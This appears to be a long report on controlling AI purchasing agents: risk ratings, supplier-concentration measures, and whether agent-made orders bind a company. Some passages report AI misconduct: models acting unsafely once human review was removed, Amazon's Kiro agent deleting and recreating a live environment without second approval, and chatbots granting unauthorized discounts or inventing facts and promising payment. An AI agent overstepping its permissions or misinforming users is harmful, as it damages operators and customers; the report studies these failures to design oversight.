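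The researchers changed one risk at a time in simulated tasks and asked 20 models for their next action. The models acted unsafely especially often when the change involved scale or human oversight. When the researchers removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, the models acted unsafely in 52.3 percent of the cases they had previously handled safely. Although the tasks were simulated and a panel of AI models judged the answers, with checks against human ratings, the results are a reason to have separate software count the affected records and look up their ratings, instead of relying on the agent to notice that an action is unusually large.

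### The 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, a tool used by customers of Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Amazon disputes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which was based on interviews with four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the software environment on which the service ran. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change, although Amazon normally requires a second person's approval.

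Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, in one of 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, according to Amazon, and no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud business.

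The two accounts differ mainly in what they call the cause. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the agent was able to use them. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would apply whether a person or an agent proposed the deletion.

Amazon calls the event brief, while the Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours. Even if it lasted that long, it had low criticality and a small blast radius, going by Amazon's description of what stopped working. Customers could not see their costs, but their own websites kept running. A rule requiring review only for critical systems might have let the deletion through. Whether that would have been a mistake depends partly on how easily Amazon could restore what the agent deleted.

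Other outages at Amazon show that an outage's length reveals little about its consequences. Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025) covers an October 2025 cloud outage that lasted only about two hours longer than the 13 hours reported for Cost Explorer but disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple and McDonald's. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) describes a March 2026 failure of Amazon's shopping site that lasted six hours, less than half the time reported for Cost Explorer, but kept customers from checking out.

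After the March outage, CNBC obtained internal Amazon documents, which Roytburg cites, describing plans for "controlled friction" when engineers change the most critical parts of the shopping site. Under those plans, changes to more critical parts would get more checking. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says that only one of several outages that week involved such a tool, without identifying which one, and that AI had written none of the code involved.

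### Where the ratings go wrong

In the one March outage that Amazon connects to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A dependency map can also go out of date. ISO recommends repeating the impact analysis periodically, for example once a year, and after significant changes. An agent can change a supplier in minutes, and engineers may start using the same controller in a second production line long before the next annual review. If that line also earns $40,000 a day, running out of controllers would cost $80,000 a day, while the map would still show $40,000.

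A missing link is especially dangerous because the software treats the item as if nothing depends on it. The company can compare the map with storeroom records of which production line actually took the controllers. It can also have a person review any action on an item that is missing from the map or that nobody has checked recently. This means many reviews at first, but each one can fill a gap in the map.

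ISO warns that some of the people who supply the ratings overstate what they need after an interruption and others understate it. A department head who rates everything critical may get faster repairs at no cost to the department. Once the rating also decides which orders wait for human review, the same person may prefer a low rating so that orders go out quickly. An estimate of the daily loss and the day on which it begins is easier to challenge than a label such as "high". ISO's practice of having senior managers rank the products first also helps, because a department then can't make its own work the top priority.

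Even an honest rating can be wrong on some dates, because a system's criticality can change over time. If an invoicing system fails for a day in the middle of a quarter, it may only cause a backlog. On the last day of the quarter, the same failure could delay the accounts and push customers' payments into the next period. If the company rates the system for its worst day, a person will have to review harmless changes all year. Using a calendar to raise the rating only in the last week of each quarter would reduce these unnecessary reviews, provided someone keeps the calendar current.

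Stock levels also affect the timing, and an agent can change them. If it cuts a 10-day safety stock of controllers by one day's supply each week, each cut looks minor, but after 10 weeks nothing is left to cover a missed delivery. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, warns that people can approve a series of individually reasonable steps without seeing where they lead. Comparing each proposed stock level with the last one a person deliberately set, rather than with last week's, would show the total reduction while there is still time to order more.

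## Supplier concentration and the time to replace a supplier

If a delivery is missed, the time the factory goes without controllers depends on whether it can buy them elsewhere. It can now, because suppliers B and C provide 60 percent of them. Under supplier A's offer, the company would stop buying from both and would then need 60 days to bring in another supplier.

CIPS's *Single sourcing vs. sole sourcing*, a guide from a professional body for purchasing staff, separates two situations that look the same on an invoice. In single sourcing, a company chooses one supplier although others are available. Supplier A would be a single source. In sole sourcing, only one supplier can provide what the company needs. A company can usually replace a single source if it has enough time, but with a sole source it may have to redesign the product or make the part itself.

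People often confuse "sole source" with "single source". NC State's *Benefits and Risks of Single Sourcing* describes how the homebuilder Beazer Homes named Kwikset its "sole" supplier of door hardware, though other companies make door locks. An agent's control system should therefore count the approved suppliers for an item instead of relying on a label in the purchasing records. But a company can depend on one supplier even when it has others on paper. Mondaq's article on supplier failures lists signs of this dependence, such as a supplier that owns the tooling or a production process designed around what one supplier can do.

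### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists developed to study how a few firms can dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

where *s*₁ is the first supplier's share of purchases, and so on for all *n* suppliers. For the controllers, the index is now

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

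After the move, supplier A would have the whole share and the index would be 1, its highest possible value. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of suppliers with equal shares that would produce the same index. That number is 2.9 now and would fall to 1 after the move.

Competition authorities use the same index to judge mergers, but their thresholds are too low to be useful here. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 0.18 (written there as 1,800) as highly concentrated. A company with three equal suppliers already has an index of 0.333. It would need six equal suppliers to fall below 0.18, and few companies want that many for one motor controller.

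The result also depends on which purchases the company counts. Suppose it spends $12 million a year on all purchases, including $240,000, or 2 percent, on controllers. If it buys nothing else from the three suppliers, moving the controllers to supplier A raises the index across all purchases by less than 0.0003, which is too little to notice in a quarterly report. The company therefore has to calculate the index separately for each item or group of items that can replace one another.

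### What spending shares leave out

An index based on spending does not measure how hard a supplier is to replace. Suppose supplier D sells the company $3,000 worth of a special connector each year and nobody else makes one that fits. D accounts for 0.025 percent of total purchases, but the line would stop without the connector, just as it would without controllers.

Suppliers can also share a source. If B and C are distributors that both buy from one factory, that factory makes 60 percent of the controllers, and the index calculated by factory is 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52 instead of 0.345. If A buys there too, the index by factory is already 1. Moving all the orders to A would add little to the company's dependence on the factory, but it would make the company more dependent on A as a business.

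In 2012 a disruption at one European plant caused a shortage of a polymer that most car-parts makers used for fuel tanks, brake components and seat fabrics. Restarting production took six months, according to MIT News. The consulting firm BCG describes a car-parts maker that spent two months using software to go through its old contracts, parts lists and audit records, and found that most of the metal parts in its product relied on steel from a single mill.

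*The Hidden Cost of Efficiency* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives a similar example from aircraft engines. Kulkarni, a business student who used to work in manufacturing at Rolls-Royce, writes that Russia once supplied about 35 percent of the world's aerospace-grade titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, manufacturers found Russian titanium several steps back in their supply chains, where they had no contracts and little right to inspect.

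The data is hard to get. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues explain in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2015) that suppliers to carmakers have historically been reluctant to say who supplies them. Kulkarni suggests requiring suppliers of the most critical parts to declare their main sources of raw material in the yearly audit. Until a company knows a source, it makes sense to record it as unknown instead of assuming that the suppliers are independent.

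Kulkarni also proposes a score that adds up the number of suppliers, their geographic concentration and their shared sources, then multiplies the total by how critical the part is. Companies mostly have this information already. A high score means high risk, but the worked example gives one point for a single supplier and two points for two, so adding a second supplier would raise the score for turbine blade forgings from 21 to 24. A company that copies the method should reverse the points for the number of suppliers.

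### Kraljic's matrix

A much older method for purchasing departments, from Kraljic's (1983) *Purchasing Must Become Supply Management*, sorts purchases by profit impact and supply risk. Profit impact covers the volume bought, its share of total purchasing cost, and its effect on product quality or business growth. Supply risk covers availability, the number of suppliers, competing demand, storage risks, and whether the company could use a substitute or make the item itself. Rating each factor as high or low gives four categories, each with its own level of decision-maker.

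| Category | Profit impact | Supply risk | Kraljic's examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | High | High | Scarce metals, high-value components | Top level, such as the vice president for purchasing |
| Bottleneck | Low | High | Electronic parts, catalysts | Department heads |
| Leverage | High | Low | Electric motors, heating oil | Chief buyer |
| Noncritical | Low | Low | Steel rods, office supplies | Buyers |

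Kraljic, writing about human buyers, assigns bottleneck items to a more senior person than leverage items, although the company usually spends less on bottleneck items. If an agent's approval limit were based only on price, leverage items would go to the more senior person instead.

The example of the controllers shows a weakness in using the matrix as a fixed list. With three suppliers, the controllers' supply risk is low, and a buyer or chief buyer could handle them. Once supplier A has all the orders, the risk is high, and a department head or the vice president should handle them. The agent's own action causes this change, so the control system should look up the category that would apply after the order. Kraljic advises updating the categories regularly because markets shift. Gelderman and Weele (2002) point out in *Strategic Direction through Purchasing Portfolio Management* that the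 matrix gives no guidelines for moving items from one category to another, even though it seemed to be the dominant approach in the profession.

"High" and "low" also leave much to judgement. Two managers could disagree about whether having three suppliers is a low risk, and neither could use the matrix to show the consequences of choosing the wrong rating.

### Time to recover and time to survive

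Simchi-Levi and colleagues express the same concern in days. They define time to recover as how long a site in the supply chain, such as a supplier's factory, takes to return to full operation after a disruption. Time to survive is how long the company can use its stock and other sources of supply to keep going without any loss of performance while that site is down. If time to survive is longer than time to recover, the disruption does no harm.

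They added time to survive because suppliers tended to give optimistic recovery times, knowing that a manufacturer wouldn't accept a long one, as Simchi-Levi explains in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*. A company can calculate time to survive largely from its own records, and then needs to question suppliers closely only where that time is short. If the company could survive for a year, a 30 percent error in the supplier's estimate hardly matters.

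After the move, the controller company's time to survive without supplier A would be 10 days, because it holds 10 days of stock. The 60 days in the controller case is the time to replace A, which differs slightly from A's time to recover. The line restarts when A resumes deliveries or a new supplier begins, whichever happens first, so using 60 days assumes that A doesn't recover sooner.

Sixty days would be quick in some industries. For a flight-critical engine part, Kulkarni estimates 8 to 12 weeks for the first inspection, 4 to 6 weeks of tests to show the process is consistent, and at least 4 weeks for the design authority to sign off. A new supplier could ship parts after 20 to 26 weeks if nothing went wrong, but something usually does, because every other manufacturer that lost the same supplier is asking the same replacement for capacity.

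### The study of Ford's suppliers

Simchi-Levi and colleagues spent three years building these measures into a system at Ford. It combined the company's parts lists, stock levels, purchasing records, production plans and profit margins into a map of which site supplies what. The software then simulated losing each site in turn for the length of its recovery time and worked out Ford's best response, using options such as reallocating stock, switching to other supplies or idling particular plants. A site's impact was the loss that remained after that response.

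In the simplest version of the model, the software chooses production to minimise the total of *f* × *l* over all products, where *f* is the profit margin on a product and *l* is the number of units lost:

*l* ≥ *d* × *t* − *s* − *y*

Here *d* is demand per day, *t* is the length of the disruption in days, *s* is stock and *y* is what the working plants can still make. The number of lost units can't be negative, so enough stock or spare production brings the loss to zero.

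The researchers examined 4,534 supplier sites. A disruption at 2,773 of them, or 61 percent, would not have reduced Ford's vehicle production. A disruption would have had a low or very low impact at another 947 sites, a medium or high impact at 406, and a very high impact at 408. This analysis found no link between what Ford spent with a supplier and what it would lose without it. According to MIT News, only about 2 percent of Ford's direct suppliers could greatly damage its profits.

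Because of the findings, Ford planned to monitor about 1,500 supplier sites more closely, while more than 400 that it already monitored turned out to pose little risk. A two-week stop at one of the sites it newly classed as high-impact would have cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue. One hidden exposure was a cheap sensor that many vehicles needed but that the purchasing group had given little attention.

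Most sites, however, had no impact, so a rule that sent every cheap part to a person for review would waste nearly as much time as one that sent every expensive part. The figures are a model's estimates based on masked data, and several of the paper's writers worked for Ford. The model assumes that Ford responds in the best possible way, so real losses might be larger. The text mentions 2,600 sites with some impact, while the chart shows 1,761, but neither total affects the result about spending.

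Knowing about an exposure also doesn't remove it. Supply Chain Dive reported that a 2018 fire at Meridian Lightweight Technologies, a single-source parts supplier, stopped production of Ford's best-selling pickup truck at its Kansas City factory.

### What the move to supplier A could cost

The Ford formula works for the controllers if the units are days of production. The line needs one day's controllers per day for 60 days, has 10 days in stock, and has no other supply:

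60 − 10 − 0 = 50 days lost

At $40,000 a day, the loss is $2.0 million. If supplier A has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, the expected loss is $40,000 a year, which is more than the $14,400 discount. On these figures the company should refuse the offer.

The calculation is sensitive to the 60 days. Each extra day adds $40,000 to the loss and $800 a year to the expected loss. If A could always resume deliveries within 28 days, the line would stop for 18 days at most and the discount would at least cover the expected loss. The 2 percent yearly chance of failure is probably the least reliable figure, but the company doesn't need to know it exactly. The discount is worth taking only if that chance is below 0.72 percent ($14,400 ÷ $2.0 million), or about once in 139 years. A purchasing manager who can't tell whether the chance is 1 or 3 percent still knows that it is too high.

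The $40,000 also assumes that B and C could cover the gap if A failed today, which would require them to increase their deliveries by two-thirds. If they couldn't increase them at all, the company would be short of 40 percent of its controllers. Its stock would fill the gap for 25 days, and the line would then run at 60 percent for the other 35, losing $560,000. The present arrangement would therefore already carry some risk, and the move would add less to it.

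| If one supplier fails today | Expected loss now, per year | Expected loss after the move | Added by the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others cover the gap | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B and C can't cover for A, and only A can fail | $11,200 | $40,000 | $28,800 |
| Nobody can cover, and each supplier has a 2% chance of failing | $24,000 | $40,000 | $16,000 |

Even the figure in the last row is slightly above $14,400. It leaves out the small chance that two suppliers fail at once and assumes the company loses earnings in proportion to the missing controllers.

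Whether B and C can help depends partly on who else needs them. Kellogg Insight's *When Supply-Chain Disruptions Strike, Preparation Is Everything* describes a model in which two rival firms compete for a limited backup supply of the same component. The firm that prepared its backup supply in advance, and draws on it efficiently, does better. If supplier A also serves the company's competitors, they will call B and C at the same time. A company that still buys from B and C may be better placed than one that dropped both for a discount.

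### Dependence through many small awards

The agent could reach the same position without proposing to move all the controller orders at once. Suppose it finds each month that supplier A is slightly cheaper and moves another 5 percent of the orders, worth $1,000 a month, to that supplier.

| Month | A | B | C | Index | Change from last month | Change since a person last decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
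| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.345 | | |
| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.365 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.395 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.435 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.485 | 0.050 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.060 | 0.200 |

If the company requires review when a single change raises the index by more than 0.10, each month's change passes without review and supplier C eventually loses all of the business. If the company instead measures the rise from the last mix of suppliers that a person approved, the order in month 4 is held for review while C still has some of the business. The 0.10 threshold is invented, and a company would set it lower for items whose shortage can stop a production line.

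Software can calculate the effect before the agent places the order. Moving a share *d* from supplier *j* to supplier *i* changes the index by 2*d*(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *d*). In month 1, the change is 2 × 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.020. The change is negative when the agent moves a small share from a large supplier to a much smaller one, so orders that spread the business don't trigger a review.

A rule based on the change in the index also avoids pointless reviews of sole-source items. Their index is always 1, so a rule based on its level would stop every reorder even though the reviewer has no other supplier to choose. The company still needs to address those items in a yearly plan for stock or redesign.

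A company can also come to depend on one supplier across many items. Suppose it buys 30 parts, each from two suppliers with equal shares, and over a year the agent gives supplier A half the orders for each part. The index for each part is still 0.5, but if A fails, the company is short of 30 parts at once and has to ask 30 other suppliers to double their deliveries. The Ford model can remove all the parts from one supplier's plant together, which would reveal this dependence. A simpler check is to count, before each award, how many critical items would depend on the supplier.

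Kulkarni explains why people miss the same pattern in aircraft manufacturing. Each manager buys one category of parts and earns good ratings for cost, delivery and quality, so nobody is responsible for the total. A company that gives each category its own agent would copy this arrangement. The check has to cover every agent's awards, including pending ones, just as a rolling total of spending does. BCG suggests risk specialists could assign a risk score to each purchasing decision. That would be a lot of work with human buyers, but software already handles every order an agent places.

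### European rules for technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to make a check of this kind. Before signing a contract for technology services that support a critical or important function, a bank or insurer must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the new contract would give it several such contracts with the same provider or with closely connected ones. If so, the firm must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different providers.

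The law therefore requires firms to consider what each new contract adds to their existing ones. The words "closely connected" prevent a firm from counting two subsidiaries of one group as independent. Firms also have to consider whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. The law sets no maximum share or index, so a bank may rely on one cloud company if it has assessed the risk and can justify the choice.

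The controller company could ask the same three questions about any award that affects a critical item, because a buyer could answer them in a few minutes without estimating probabilities.

### The case for fewer suppliers

Companies have good reasons to concentrate their purchases. The usual reason, according to CIPS, is lower cost, because suppliers offer better deals for more business. Kraljic estimated that doubling the volume bought from one supplier could often cut the cost of car parts by as much as 4 percent. Supplier A's discount of about 6 percent of the year's purchases, in return for two and a half times its present share, is plausible. NC State adds that using one supplier reduces training, the cost of quality and variation between products.

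Close cooperation also tends to reduce the number of suppliers, because few companies can develop a part jointly with three competing suppliers. *Single versus multiple sourcing* argues that risk analysis of both approaches follows stereotypes, which treat disruption as a problem of single sourcing alone. Kraljic advised a weak buyer of a scarce item to combine its scattered orders with one supplier in the short term, accept a high price, and look for alternatives over the longer term. Small orders spread over three suppliers might give the buyer low priority with all of them.

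Spreading orders across suppliers also costs money. In Kulkarni's illustrative figures for a turbine part, approving a second supplier costs $1.2 million and keeping it ready with small regular orders costs $0.4 million a year, or $3.2 million in total over five years. Losing the only supplier would cost about $67 million. Kulkarni's ratio of 21 to 1 between these amounts doesn't account for the chance that the loss never happens. If the second supplier would prevent the whole loss, it saves money on average when the chance of losing the first is above roughly 5 percent over the five years.

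For cheap parts with a high impact, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found drawbacks to extra stock, a second factory and a second supplier. Extra stock conflicts with a policy of minimizing inventory. A customer that spends little can't insist that a supplier open a second factory, and a second supplier may be hard to find because a few large manufacturers often dominate the market. The researchers suggest redesigning products around standard components, so that the company buys more from each supplier and gains influence over it. Talluri (2026), in *Building Resilient Supply Chains*, likewise rates flexibility, such as the ability to change production volumes or the mix of products, as more effective than extra stock or extra suppliers.

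In the controller case, however, extra stock could be the cheapest option. Another 50 days' worth of controllers would cost about $33,000 and would keep the line running for the whole 60 days it takes to replace supplier A. If storage, insurance and the money tied up cost 20 percent of the stock's value each year, the company would pay about $6,600 a year and keep about $7,800 of the discount. It would have to build up the stock while B and C were still delivering, and the stock could lose much of its value if engineers changed the design. A single $33,000 order also exceeds the agent's $25,000 limit, so under the present rule a person would have to approve the extra stock, which makes the agreement safer, even though the agreement itself goes out without review.

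## Contractual implications of what an agent agrees to

The agent can accept the terms of Supplier A's offer without anyone in the company reading them. The year's minimum purchase matters only if the agent's order legally binds the company. An ordinary order almost certainly binds it, although courts have decided few cases and some harder questions remain open.

### Whether the order binds the company

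The word "agent" causes confusion because in law it already means a person or firm that acts for someone else, called the principal, and can commit the principal to a contract. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of this area of law, argues that AI agents don't fit the definition. As *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) explains, she regards them as instruments that developers create and users deploy, and thinks their ability to work unsupervised makes no legal difference. On this view, an order the software sends is the company's own order, as if a buyer had typed it into a web form.

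American statutes support the same conclusion. Nearly every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a standard text. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions* is that state's version of section 14. Under this section, the electronic agents of two companies can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. If supplier A's sales software accepts the controller order at 3 a.m., the two companies can have a contract before either opens for business.

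Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law and doesn't settle attribution, the question of whose act the order was. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) finds the same gap in the federal E-SIGN Act. Under that Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Judges still have to decide when an agent's action meets that condition.

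The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) set out a more detailed rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one lets the two companies agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Without one, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and a company can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's official guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the controller case, the buyer did all three.

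Attribution is separate from liability. Once a court has decided whose act the order was, it applies ordinary contract law to determine the legal consequences, including whether the company can get out of the contract because of a mistake.

Countries that enact the model law can add a rule that prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British firm's chatbot to raise a discount to 80 percent. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the firm cancelled it. Under the optional rule, the firm could use that hour of persuasion as evidence that the customer knew the discount was a mistake.

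Supplier A has no such reason for doubt, because it is ordinary for a buyer to accept a minimum purchase in return for a discount of about 6 percent. The rule could protect a company from an absurd agreement, but it is little help when the agreement is bad but plausible.

### Why an internal limit may not help

The company might argue that the agent had no authority to accept a year's commitment. Under agency law, a person has actual authority if the principal granted it, expressly or by implication, and apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the person has permission.

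An English court applied both ideas in *Ion Surety v Shapoorji Pallonji Mideast* (2026), a dispute about a construction project. An employee had signed a promise to cover another firm's losses, and his company later argued that he had no power to sign it. The court found that he had actual authority, and that apparent authority would have bound the company even if he hadn't. Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business* (2026) concludes from the case that internal limits don't necessarily protect a company from outsiders.

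That case concerned a human signatory. If DeMott is right, a court would look at what the company itself appeared to agree to, not at what authority the software had. Either approach probably leads to the same result for the controllers. Supplier A receives an order through the company's account and has never seen the company's $25,000 approval limit, which the order doesn't exceed anyway.

The company would be in a stronger position if it told its suppliers in writing that the agent may place only single orders and that any longer commitment needs a named buyer's signature. Putting these limits in its contracts would be better still. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the model law doesn't override a contract term that requires a person to take part in an action. Standard wording may also become available. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez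 de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for companies that contract through software, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

A company can lose this protection through its later conduct. If its managers discover the agreement with supplier A and keep taking the discounted deliveries, a court may conclude that they accepted it retroactively, which lawyers call ratification. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* lists ratification among the existing principles that could bind companies to contracts their AI agents negotiate.

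### What courts have decided

The best-known legal decision concerns a chatbot that gave information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

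In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member rejected this argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never produced them.

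Moffatt v. Air Canada is weaker authority for purchasing agents than its fame suggests. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. It hears small claims in one Canadian province, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow its decisions.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and the system invented a campus. When he challenged it, the system promised to compensate him if it was wrong (with 100,000 yuan, according to Gowling WLG) and suggested that he sue. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Sixth Tone reports that the court gave two reasons: an AI system can't make a legally binding statement of intent by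 itself, and the developer had not authorised the system to speak for the company.

The Canadian and Chinese decisions conflict less than they appear to. Neither treated the software as a legal person, and the facts differed. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its fares, while the Chinese developer had never offered its system as a way to agree on compensation. A purchasing agent is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, because the company gives it an account with the supplier and tells it to place orders.

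Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent makes purchases on Amazon's website for customers. On 4 August 2026, a US appeals court held that the customer who gives the agent a task is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The decision concerned a preliminary injunction under computer-access laws and left room for claims under contract law and a website's terms of service, as Ballard Spahr (2026) points out. A court that applied the same reasoning to a contract would probably treat an agent's purchase as the act of the company using the agent.

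In California, a defendant that developed or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

The hardest open question is what a company "intended" or "knew" when nobody in it was aware of the transaction. This question often arises in contract law, for example when a party claims to have made a mistake. UNCITRAL's members considered a rule for automated systems but left the question to judges. Patel explains in *Contracting by agent* that agreement is difficult to locate because it is spread across settings, permissions and the events of the transaction. Until courts settle such points, a company should plan as if its agent's orders bind it.

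### What an action can do to a contract

An agent's action can create or break an obligation, start a deadline or give up a right. UNCITRAL's guide treats changing a contract, ending it and using rights under it as automated actions, so an agent may be able to do these things without a person, just as it can place an order. The table gives invented examples.

| Effect | What the agent does | What may follow |
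|---|---|---|
| Minimum purchase | Accepts a lower price for packaging film | The company must buy 50 tonnes this year or pay for the shortfall |
| Exclusivity | Joins a courier's discount scheme | The company may not use other couriers in the region |
| Automatic renewal | Does nothing before the deadline for cancelling a $60,000 subscription | The company pays for another year |
| Breach | Moves orders to a cheaper supplier | The old supplier had a promise of 30% of the business and claims damages |
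| Penalty | Postpones a delivery by a week | The company owes a rescheduling fee |
| Notice period | Tells a supplier that the company won't need more deliveries | The contract ends in 90 days |
| Waiver by conduct | Accepts six late deliveries without objecting | The company may lose the right to cancel over the seventh |

A control that examines only proposed actions will miss automatic renewals, because the agent doesn't propose them. The company also needs a calendar of cancellation deadlines that gives someone enough warning to decide whether to renew.

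An agent's agreement with one supplier can break the company's contract with another. If the controller company had promised supplier B 30 percent of its purchases, giving all of them to supplier A would break that promise, and the agent would not find the promise in A's offer. The check therefore has to cover every contract for the item, including those with suppliers about to lose business.

Waiver is easy to overlook because each step is harmless on its own. A buyer can reasonably accept one late delivery, but after six the supplier may argue that the delivery dates are no longer binding. Many contracts include a clause stating that a party doesn't give up a right by staying silent, though legal systems differ on how far this protects a company that has repeatedly ignored its own terms. An agent can reduce the risk by sending a standard reservation of rights each time it accepts late goods.

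Clerical work can also change a contract. In many legal systems, a supplier's confirmation that alters the terms of an order may count as a new offer, which the buyer can accept by taking the goods. Agents at Lemvigh-Müller, the Danish wholesaler, update the company's records from suppliers' confirmations. If an agent copies only the new delivery date from a confirmation that also shortens the warranty, the company could accept the shorter warranty without anyone noticing.

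### How a $20,000 order becomes a year's obligation

When the agent accepts supplier A's offer with a first order of $20,000, it commits the company to buying another $220,000 of controllers over the year. If the company's need for controllers falls by half after the first month, it will use only $110,000 of that remaining amount. It must then buy the rest for stock, negotiate with A, or cancel and pay the 30 percent charge.

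A reviewer can freely refuse only the first monthly order, because the other 11 carry out a decision the company has already made. If the company later cut the agent's limit to $15,000, each of those 11 would go to a person for approval. But refusing one would save nothing unless the company could make up the purchase later in the year, and it might put the company in breach.

A lawyer would also want to know what "all the business" means in supplier A's offer. It may be a condition of the discount, in which case buying a few controllers from supplier B would cost the company some or all of its $14,400. If it is a promise of exclusivity, the same purchase would break the contract, so the company could not keep B ready with small regular orders in case A fails.

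The agent's summary could be "6 percent discount, single supplier" for both versions, so the person reviewing the order should see the clause itself beside the summary.

### Comparing an order with the contract

A company can't send every order to a lawyer, but software can compare most orders with terms that lawyers have already approved. The software first extracts the important clauses from each contract into structured fields, such as the minimum purchase, notice period and renewal date. Each field should link to the original wording so that a reviewer can check it.

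Lawyers then decide which clauses each type of action can affect. A new order may involve minimum purchases and exclusivity, while a cancellation involves notice periods and charges. This keeps the check quick, because an agent changing a delivery date doesn't need to examine the whole contract.

The software compares the relevant fields with the company's approved positions, which lawyers often call a playbook, and sends any departure from them to a lawyer. The approved positions below are invented for the controller company, and the last row assumes the software found no renewal clause.

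| Term | Supplier A's offer | Approved position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum purchase | $240,000 over 12 months | None without a buyer's approval | Lawyer |
| Exclusivity | All controller purchases | Never for parts that can stop production | Lawyer |
| Cancellation | 30% charge after 48 hours | No charge before the goods ship | Lawyer |
| Automatic renewal | No clause found | None | Check whether the documents are complete |

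If contract-review software leaves the renewal field blank, the contract may not renew, the software may have missed the clause, or the clause may be in a document the software never received. Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment more important* describes a company whose lawyers spend weeks negotiating a software contract, after which an administrator switches on a new feature under separate online terms that the lawyers have never seen. Contract-review software can find conflicts between documents once it has them all, but a person has to ask whether any are missing. The same article accepts that AI can flag a liability limit of one year's fees where the company wanted two. Deciding whether one year's fees is enough for a particular deal still takes judgement and knowledge of the technology.

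The company should also save the exact terms the agent accepted, because online terms change and two companies may later disagree about what their software agreed to. Air Canada's failure to produce its own contract is a warning, since a company can't rely on a clause it can't show a court.

### Why a missed clause matters most

The check depends on how accurately the software extracts contract terms, and a single accuracy figure can hide the worst errors. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, of which 50 renew automatically. Its software finds 45 of these renewal clauses and wrongly reports renewal clauses in 30 other contracts. It has classified 96.5% of the contracts correctly, but it has missed 10% of the renewal clauses, and 40% of the ones it reported do not exist.

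| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: all contracts classified correctly | (45 + 920) ÷ 1,000 | 96.5% |
| Precision: reported clauses that are real | 45 ÷ 75 | 60% |
| Recall: real clauses that the software finds | 45 ÷ 50 | 90% |

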